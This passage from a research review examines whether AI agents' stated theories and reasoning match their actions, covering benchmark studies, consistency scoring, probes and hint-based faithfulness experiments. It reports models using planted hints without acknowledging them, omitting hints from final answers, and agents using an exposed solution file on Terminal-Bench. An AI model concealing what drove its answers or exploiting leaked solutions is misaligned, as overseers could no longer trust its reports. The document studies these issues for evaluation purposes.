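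On Terminal-Bench, more reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to interact with a solution it had seen. It did so 17.65% of the time at the lowest reasoning setting and 45.69% at the highest. On SWE-Bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software, a special tool for editing files made agents less likely to use the solution, though it improved their overall results. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents fall back on familiar ways of using the tool instead of examining their surroundings.

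They conclude that the agents lack curiosity. But an agent might also leave a file called "solution" alone because using it looks like cheating. The interaction rate can't distinguish an agent that overlooked the file from one that decided not to open it, although the agent's written reasoning might. The test also doesn't have agents report how they think the environment works, so the interaction rate measures their behaviour but not whether it is consistent with a stated theory.

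### Recording conflicts while the agent works

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that changes to the harness alone can't fix the problems they found. In their statistical analysis, the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. But they compared only two harnesses, ReAct and one with more structured tool calls. Neither was designed to track which results contradict which hypotheses, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well a harness that does this would work.

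*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one such harness, which requires an agent to record how strongly it believes each hypothesis and to tie every change in belief to a piece of evidence. For comparison, the researchers examined an agent that only made plans. It moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, but never stated a belief and updated it.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* describes a harness, EpiCompass, that does more of the checking itself. After each experiment, it replays all of the agent's hypotheses on all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. In the earlier example, where the agent proposed an inverse-square law, EpiCompass should mark the measurement at a distance of 4 as a conflict. A tester could run the same replay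 afterwards, but EpiCompass shows the agent the conflict while the agent can still act on it.

The language model then assigns a degree of belief to each hypothesis. When the agent first tries to submit an answer, it has to review the whole record and then confirm the answer, change it or run more experiments. Across three models, EpiCompass's largest gains over the best of three other methods were a 94.1% reduction in prediction error on DiscoverPhysics and a 19.9% relative increase in symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench.

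The researchers also classified the failed runs of a ReAct agent that used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In roughly a quarter of them, the main problem was that the agent kept a hypothesis after recognising that the evidence conflicted with it. This category is narrower than the patterns Ríos-García and colleagues coded, because it includes only runs in which the agent noticed the conflict. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents revise their hypotheses successfully.

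In the main experiments, the benchmarks score only the final law or explanation. Testers could also score the conflict labels, which already show how many of the agent's own results contradict the theory it submits.

### Do actions imply the beliefs that agents state?

An agent's choices can also be evidence of what it believes. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, compared beliefs inferred from models' choices with beliefs stated in their written reasoning. In these optimisation tasks, the models look for the best combination of ingredients or conditions and are not asked to explain how the environment works.

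In one task, a model tries to improve a chemical reaction by choosing among 1,728 combinations of base, ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), solvent, temperature and concentration. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes five combinations and sees their results, which come from a table of real experiments. The score measures how quickly it finds good combinations. The comparison of beliefs is a later analysis.

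To extract stated beliefs, the researchers had GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimate how likely the model thought each option was to belong to the best combination. To infer beliefs from actions, they counted how often each option appeared in the proposed batch. Their formula is equivalent to

action belief = (times the option was chosen + 1) ÷ (number of options + batch size)

If there are four bases and the model uses one of them in three of its five proposals, the action belief for that base is 4/9, or about 0.44. A base it doesn't use gets 1/9, or about 0.11.

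Stated and action beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 and a rank correlation of 0.55 across 13,484 pieces of reasoning from five models. The rank correlation may be lower partly because all unused options of the same type get the same action belief, while GPT-5-mini can give them slightly different probabilities.

Part of the agreement arises because GPT-5-mini could see which combinations the model finally chose. Akke and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it isn't the main explanation. In 35% of batches, an option with the highest stated belief did not appear in the batch, so GPT-5-mini's estimates weren't simply copied from the choices. The choices could still have influenced the estimates. Repeating the extraction with the final choices removed from the text would show how much they matter.

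The researchers also used the stated beliefs to study how models respond to new results. If a chemist expects a ligand to look better after the next experiment, they should already rate it more highly. A rational agent therefore can't predict the direction in which its own belief will move. The researchers tested this by fitting

change in belief = constant + M × current belief

For a rational agent, M is zero. A positive M means that strong beliefs tend to grow stronger whatever the results, and a negative M means that the agent overreacts to results. Errors in measuring the beliefs also make M negative, because an estimate that is too high in one round will usually be followed by a lower one. In a simulated rational agent, such errors produced an M of −0.035, which a correction brought to about 0.002.

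After the correction, all the models still overreacted. Ríos-García and colleagues instead found that agents ignored evidence, but the tasks differ too. Here, the prompt lists every result in every round, and the model then has to respond to that list. An agent working on a long scientific task has many more chances to overlook a result.

### Intending to explore

The models often wrote that they wanted to explore. Akke and colleagues found exploratory hypotheses, such as that an untested ligand might work well, in 92% of the reasoning. GPT-5-mini also rated each round's intention to explore from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this rating with several measures of what the model did, including novelty:

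novelty = smallest number of components that differ from any earlier experiment ÷ total number of components

If a model tries a new ligand but keeps the base, solvent, temperature and concentration of an earlier experiment, the experiment's novelty is 1/5. For models without extra tools, a round's novelty was uncorrelated with how strongly the model expressed an intention to explore.

The researchers attribute this apparent mismatch between words and actions to a lack of ability. In their view, the models do try to explore and choose the options they name as worth exploring, but they can't tell which combinations would be most informative and instead stay close to the experiments listed in the prompt.

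The models' stated hypotheses clearly had some relation to the experiments they chose. In the first five rounds, they chose roughly 65–88% of the options they had marked for exploration and only about 8–26% of those they had advised against. For 94% of exploratory hypotheses, the model chose at least one of the options named, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The reaction task has only three temperatures, so five random choices would include any given temperature about 87% of the time.

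Some of the low novelty may also have been deliberate. Changing only the ligand is a good way to find out what the ligand does, but such an experiment scores as barely exploratory on the novelty measure. The intention to explore did correlate weakly and positively with the number of new options a model tried, as one would expect if models were introducing new options one at a time. But this can't fully explain the low novelty, because the models also tried fewer new options than random selection would have.

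The researchers tested their explanation by giving the models a statistical tool that estimates how uncertain each combination is. With the tool, the intention to explore became positively correlated with novelty, and the correlation grew stronger when they also removed the list of earlier results from the prompt. This fits the idea that the models intended to explore but couldn't identify which combinations to try. However, a model without the list depends on the tool to find promising combinations, so the stronger correlation doesn't show that the model itself became better at recognising them.

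When the researchers added a sentence asking models to consider every candidate and the need to reduce uncertainty, novelty stayed about the same. This would be expected if the models lacked the ability to explore, but they may already have been trying to do so in their own way. The researchers note that one prompt isn't enough to support a stronger claim.

Lack of ability is a plausible explanation, and more so here than in Gemma 2's button game, because finding an informative experiment among 1,728 combinations is hard. A simple, more direct test would be to show a model the earlier results and a few candidate experiments, then ask which candidate differs most from those already tried. If the model usually chose wrongly, it would lack the ability. If it chose correctly but still proposed familiar combinations in rounds where its stated aim was to explore, the gap would be between that aim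 and the experiments it proposes.

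## What agreement between report and behaviour would prove

None of the benchmarks for hidden rules scores agents on whether they act on their own theories. Such a score would be simple to calculate, but it is harder to say what a high score would prove.

### Scoring 20 choices

In an invented example, an agent reports that a door opens only when the lever is up and the player is on a blue tile. The rival theory is that only the lever matters. The tester puts the agent in 20 positions, offers it two actions in each, and counts how often it chooses the action that follows from its report.

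| Position | Report recommends | Rival recommends | Choices | Choices that match the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever down | Raise the lever | Raise the lever | 5 | 5 |
| Lever up, on blue | Open | Open | 3 | 3 |
| Lever up, on grey | Walk to blue | Open | 12 | 9 |
| Total | | | 20 | 17 |

The agent's choices match its report 17 times out of 20, or 85%. But in eight of the positions both theories recommend the same action, so those choices say nothing about which theory the agent follows. Only the 12 choices from grey tiles are diagnostic:

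consistency = diagnostic choices that match the report ÷ all diagnostic choices = 9/12 = 75%

The raw figure is misleading because it depends on how many choices the tester includes on which the theories agree. With 80 more of these, the same agent could score 97 out of 100. An agent that always followed the rival theory would still match the report in 40% of the original 20 choices, and one that tossed a coin on grey tiles would match it in 70% on average.

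Even the 75% is weak evidence. If the agent tossed a coin for each diagnostic choice, the probability of nine or more matches would be

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 2¹² = 299/4096, or about 7%

where the four numbers count the ways to get 9, 10, 11 and 12 matches. The result does make it very unlikely that the agent follows the rival theory with occasional slips. If it departed from that theory 10% of the time, it would match the report nine or more times in fewer than one run in a million. But the result hardly separates an agent that follows its report with 10% slips, which would get exactly nine matches in about 9% of runs, from a coin-tosser, which would do so in about 5%. More choices would help. A coin-tosser would get 36 or more matches out of 48 less than once in a thousand runs.

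The calculation also assumes that the 12 choices are independent. An agent that habitually takes two steps before trying any door would make the same choice from every grey tile, and the tester would be counting one habit as 12 separate pieces of evidence. The habit is also a rival explanation for the agent's choices, so the tester should include positions where following the habit would lead to a different action than following the report.

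### Agents that answer while still unsure

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this consistency score. Its agents look for a hidden answer, such as which of four cups covers a red cylinder. Before each action, the agent writes down the answers it still considers possible. If it writes "cups 2, 4", it should lift another cup, because it has been told to answer only when the evidence settles the question.

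The three models guessed in 3–68% of the turns where the evidence was insufficient and they had themselves listed several possible answers, depending on the model and the benchmark. The agent has to find a hidden fact here rather than a rule, but its choice to guess or check still helps show whether it acts on the uncertainty it reports. Lifting a cup takes little skill, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the guessing.

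The researchers then trained the models with a reward based on the evidence. A simulator worked out which answers the observations still allowed, and the reward heavily penalised answering too soon. The line about possible answers did not affect the reward. After training, the agents' answers contradicted their own line on only 0.1–2.2% of such turns, and their accuracy averaged 17.1 percentage points higher than that of untrained models that wrote no such line.

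However, their stated beliefs did not become reliably more accurate, so an agent can become more consistent without knowing more. On a set of games similar to its training games, the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's lines that named exactly the possible answers fell from 46.8% to 41.0%, while its share of correct final answers rose from 24.5% to 36.2%.

### When a good agent departs from its theory

In the invented run, the agent tried the door from a grey tile three times. If it could still learn from the result, those may have been its best choices. For example, it might think there is a 30% chance that colour doesn't matter, expect to open ten more doors, and need three moves to reach a blue tile each time. Trying the door from grey takes one move and would save an average of 0.3 × 10 × 3 = 9 moves. Under the agent's theory, the way to open this door is to walk to a blue tile, but a sensible agent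 would test the theory first.

*Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example from Alchemy, a game in which players dip stones in potions to make them more valuable. Gemini 2.5 had one stone left, worth −1, and expected none of its potions to improve the stone. It dipped the stone in a red potion instead of ending the round, to test its hypothesis that red turns blue stones purple. A score that compared this move with the highest-scoring move would count it as a departure from the model's theory.

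*EvoBelief* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the two purposes apart. It stores each hypothesis in the form "if condition C holds and the agent does A, then Y will follow". Until a hypothesis has passed a test, the agent can use it to justify an experiment but not a move towards the goal. However, *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) points out that checking a belief can use up actions that the task needs, so an agent may have a more accurate picture of its world and still do worse at the task.

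A tester could avoid the problem by scoring only choices made after exploration, when the agent gets no more feedback and so has nothing to gain from experimenting. To score choices during exploration, the tester would have to ask the agent whether it is making each move to win or to learn. The agent could then excuse any inconsistent move by calling it an experiment, so it should also have to state the result it expects before each move.

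### Reports rebuilt from the record

Even a perfect consistency score would not prove that the report is faithful, because the agent may have repeated actions that had worked before and inferred a rule from the log only when the tester asked for one. A model that had never played could write the same rule after seeing in the log that every success was on blue.

An agent is especially likely to rebuild its report in this way when the harness deletes its earlier reasoning. In the experiments by Sin and colleagues, the agent sees its past actions, their results and its latest line about possible answers, but not the reasoning behind its earlier moves. If asked to explain a move from ten turns ago, it can only reconstruct a reason.

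One way to check for this is to find out whether an agent's own explanation is more informative than an outsider's. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did so for ordinary yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A model gave its answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

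gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Like the diagnostic choices in the door example, this formula excludes behaviour that an observer could have predicted anyway.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an observer lacks.

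But 5–15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

This is good evidence that explanations help predict later choices. It doesn't show that they describe the process behind those choices, because a rule that the agent never applied could predict its moves equally well. The comparison with outsiders would be easy to repeat in a hidden-rule world. A tester could give another model the log of probes and results, have it write a theory of how the agent chooses, and see whether the agent's own report predicts its next diagnostic choices better than that theory does. If it doesn't, the report may contain nothing that an outsider couldn't infer from the log.

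### Hints that models use without mentioning

Most recent experiments on the faithfulness of reasoning use planted hints. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then add a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) summarises a 2025 Anthropic study in which reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, often did not mention the hint. For some types of hint, they acknowledged it only 25% of the time.

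The result depends heavily on which text the researchers read. Many models write long private reasoning and then a short answer for the user. In *Lie to Me* (2026), gpt-oss-120b acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its private reasoning and in none of its answers. For Step-3.5-Flash, the figures were 97.8% and 3.0%. The paper calls this suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the omission needn't be an attempt to hide anything. Still, a tester who takes an agent's theory only from its final answer could miss something the agent wrote in its private reasoning.

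The result also depends on the checking method. In *Lie to Me*, two automatic methods rated 69.7% and 82.6% of the same responses faithful, a difference large enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions the premise that faithful reasoning has to mention the hint. A model might mention the hint only while checking its final answer, when the hint had no influence, so a search for the relevant words can count an irrelevant remark as an honest one. Reasoning can also omit the hint and still show the steps that led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) has the model continue its reasoning many times from different points. If the hinted answer becomes more likely after a particular sentence, the researchers can see where the hint had its effect, even if the text never mentions it.

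These experiments have an advantage over hidden-rule benchmarks because the researchers planted the cause and so know what it was. A tester could do the same in the room with the door by hanging up a sign that reads "this door likes blue". If an agent then walks to blue tiles from its first move and later claims to have discovered the rule by experiment, it has stated the rule correctly but misreported how it learned it.

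### Predictions before each probe

Asking for a prediction before each probe is the easiest of the stronger tests to add. For example, the agent writes "it will stay shut" before it tries the door from a grey tile. It hasn't seen the result yet, so it can't fit its prediction to it. The tester can compare the prediction with both the result and the agent's theory. If the agent's theory is that only the lever matters, but it predicts that the door will stay shut on grey, it isn't using that theory to predict.

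The *EvoSCM* agent already records predictions in the unfamiliar worlds of DiscoverPhysics, but its harness generates them from the agent's theories, so they can't reveal a mismatch between report and behaviour.

The scoring rule matters too. Sin and colleagues considered a standard score that penalises a list of possible answers much more for omitting an answer that could be right than for including one that could not. They say agents would learn to hedge if this score were used alone. An agent that predicts "the door may or may not open" is never wrong, so a tester should also reward predictions for ruling out outcomes.

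### Changing the stated theory

If a theory guides an agent's choices, changing the theory should change those choices. *Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this idea to single reasoning steps. It replaces one step with a thought that contradicts it, reruns the agent from that point, and compares the new answer with the old one.

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the notes that agents keep about earlier tasks. Depending on the agent, these notes were records of past successes, short written lessons, or both. The researchers deleted the notes, scrambled them, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols. The experiments covered 13 models and nine sets of tasks, including web browsing, household chores and question answering.

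Damaging the records of past successes usually made the agents much worse, but damaging the written lessons made little difference. For one agent whose only experience was its written lessons, removing them lowered its success rate on four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols hardly did. The agent apparently benefited from the presence of the text rather than its content.

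These results may not carry over to environments with hidden rules. The models knew a lot about websites and kitchens, and the researchers found that many of the lessons were too vague to help. In an unfamiliar world, a note such as "the door needs a blue tile" is specific, and the model can't have learned it in training. The success rate can also stay the same while individual moves change. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an agent's notes explain its behaviour.

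Text that comes immediately before a decision has much more influence. Okcu and colleagues took pairs of decisions in which gpt-oss-20b had made different moves on its map with a key and a door. They gave the model the map from one decision and the opening part of the reasoning from the other, then made it choose at once. It gave a 60–67% probability to the move it had originally made with that reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made with that map. In a second experiment, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time.

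A good agent doesn't follow every text it is given, though. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gave models a choice between two actions in simulated households, along with a plausible but wrong argument for the worse one. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time, compared with 28.25% after it was trained to judge actions critically. The trained model still relied on its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning first. Under the simplest version of the editing test, the trained model would look less faithful because it ignored the wrong argument more often.

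The same difficulty would arise in the room with the door. If the tester changes "blue" to "grey" in the agent's notes but leaves the log of its attempts unchanged, a careful agent will notice the conflict and ignore the note. If the tester also deletes the log, the agent has nothing but the note to rely on, so following it would show only that the agent can follow instructions.

A tester could use Agent C to check whether a report guides behaviour. Agent C reported that only the lever matters, but it had tried the door only from blue tiles, so its log fits the true rule equally well. The tester could add "and the player must be on blue" to the report and change nothing else. If the agent then started walking to blue tiles, the change must have come from the report, because the evidence favours neither version. If it still tried the door from grey tiles, the edited report wasn't guiding its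 choice.

Nobody appears to have run such a test on an agent while it explores an unfamiliar world. In the closest experiment, Gao and colleagues removed the rules that their harness had learned about office software, and showed that having the rules helped. Given the findings of Zhao and colleagues, it would be worth repeating the experiment with false rules of the same length.

### Reading rules from inside the model

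Researchers can also look for the agent's beliefs in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They train a small program, also called a probe, to predict some fact from these numbers, then test it on situations it hasn't seen. Okcu and colleagues used probes to tell from gpt-oss-20b's activations whether it held the key and whether the door was open. The probes were right every time on activations from before the model's reasoning, and about 89% of the time on those from just after it.

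Finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers could also predict from the activations how settled the model's choice was, but editing those activations to steer it towards a particular move succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random edit of the same size. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 pieces of reasoning text with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. The researchers note that other edits might work better.

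Their measurements also show that the connection between the facts a model states and the choices it makes can be loose. They repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning to ask for its preferred move and six facts about its situation. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers became right or wrong in only 14 of those cases. Most of the changes in move probably came from planning a route, because the whole map was visible and the model had little to discover about its situation.

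Because the map was visible, the study doesn't fill the gap for hidden rules. The model didn't have to explore, and the probes looked for facts such as "the door is open", not rules such as "the door needs a blue tile". To decode a rule, researchers would need many runs in which a model had learned different rules for the same door. They would also need to make sure that their probe didn't simply detect how often the log mentions blue. No one seems to have published a comparison of an exploring agent's stated rules with rules decoded this way.

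### Asking can change the agent

All these comparisons assume that the agent would have behaved the same way if nobody had asked for its theory. The Alchemy experiments by Sawyer and colleagues, which their 2025 revision extends to newer models, give reason to doubt this. The stones in the game vary in size, colour and shape, and a hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for ten rounds, while the stones and potions on offer change each round. An agent that works out the chemistry in the early rounds should score higher in the later ones.

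The researchers compared the first round with the average of the last five. With no extra help, none of the four models improved significantly, although Gemini 2.5 may have had little room to improve because it already did well in the first round. When the researchers had the models write a summary after each round of what they had learned, Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o improved significantly over the ten rounds, but o4-mini did not. The average scores of all four went up.

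A summary of how potions work is a theory report. If a tester had requested one after every round just to see what the agent believed, the requests would have caused an agent that wasn't learning to start learning.

The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten games per condition. Its cause is also uncertain, because asking for summaries wasn't the only change. Without summaries, the agent saw the complete history of the game, whereas with them it saw only its latest summary and the current round. The improvement could have come from writing the summary, from being able to consult it, or from no longer having to search a long record. Two more conditions would help separate these causes. In one, the agent would write summaries but never see them again. In the other, it would keep both the summaries and the full history.

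Sin and colleagues found a smaller effect with a shorter report. Accuracy rose in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark when untrained models wrote down the possible answers before each action, and the average gain across all nine was 3.8 points. One model gained 11.6 points on one benchmark. Here too, the agent saw its latest report on the next turn, so the report also served as a memory.

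### Asking a copy instead

The tester can avoid disturbing the agent by asking questions in a copy of the conversation and then discarding the copy, as in *ExplorationBench*. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) uses a similar method with household agents. It adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether the key is in the box, to the history so far and gives the result to the same model. The answers correlate with the agent's behaviour, which is some evidence that they measure something relevant.

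The tester can also ask the same question many times, using a fresh copy of the agent each time. Inside the run, the first answer would influence all the later ones. If five copies give three different theories, agreement between any one of them and the agent's next move is partly luck.

But the agent may not have had the copy's theory while it was acting. Asking the copy for a theory may cause it to work out a rule for the first time, and deleting the copy deletes that rule, so the original agent continues without it. A mismatch between the copy's report and the agent's next move could mean that the agent ignores its theory, or that it never formed one.

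If testers ask for the rules inside the run, the agent can read its earlier report and may act on it because it is there. This would raise its consistency score. The score might fairly describe an agent that always keeps such notes, but it would be weak evidence about the same agent without them. Testers could also run a version in which they question a copy of the agent outside the run, and compare the two. If diagnostic consistency is 75% with reports inside the run and 55% with copies, asking probably caused some of the agreement in the first version.

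### Is a true and useful theory enough?

There is a good case for leaving the comparison between report and behaviour out of a capability benchmark. If the benchmark is meant to test whether an agent can discover how a new world works, a true theory that predicts new cases is sufficient evidence, however the agent arrived at it. People judge a scientist's theory by whether it holds up, not by whether it describes the scientist's thoughts. A consistency score would also add sources of error, since it depends on the choice of rival theory, the number of diagnostic choices and the way the tester asks.

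Some mathematical results suggest that a benchmark may not need the agent's report. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains one of them with a thermostat, which keeps a room at the right temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. An agent that kept succeeding after someone changed those mechanisms in many ways would need a model of what each one does. *General agents contain world models* (2025) presents a procedure for recovering such a model from an agent's behaviour, with a limit on the error. By this argument, a tester who varied the door's rules widely enough could learn what the agent knows by watching it.

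The argument is convincing about what the agent knows, but it doesn't cover the agent's description of that knowledge, which agent D gets wrong. The recovered model would be a good standard for checking the report, because it comes from the agent's choices rather than its words.

How much this matters depends on what people do with the report. Someone who only wants to know how the door works can use agent B's theory and ignore what B does next, but someone deciding whether to let B act in the second room can't ignore B's behaviour. Even when the goal is only to measure capability, a consistency score can help explain a failure. The untrained agents that Sin and colleagues studied often wrote that several cups were still possible and then guessed. A score for correct answers alone would have suggested that they couldn't read the evidence.
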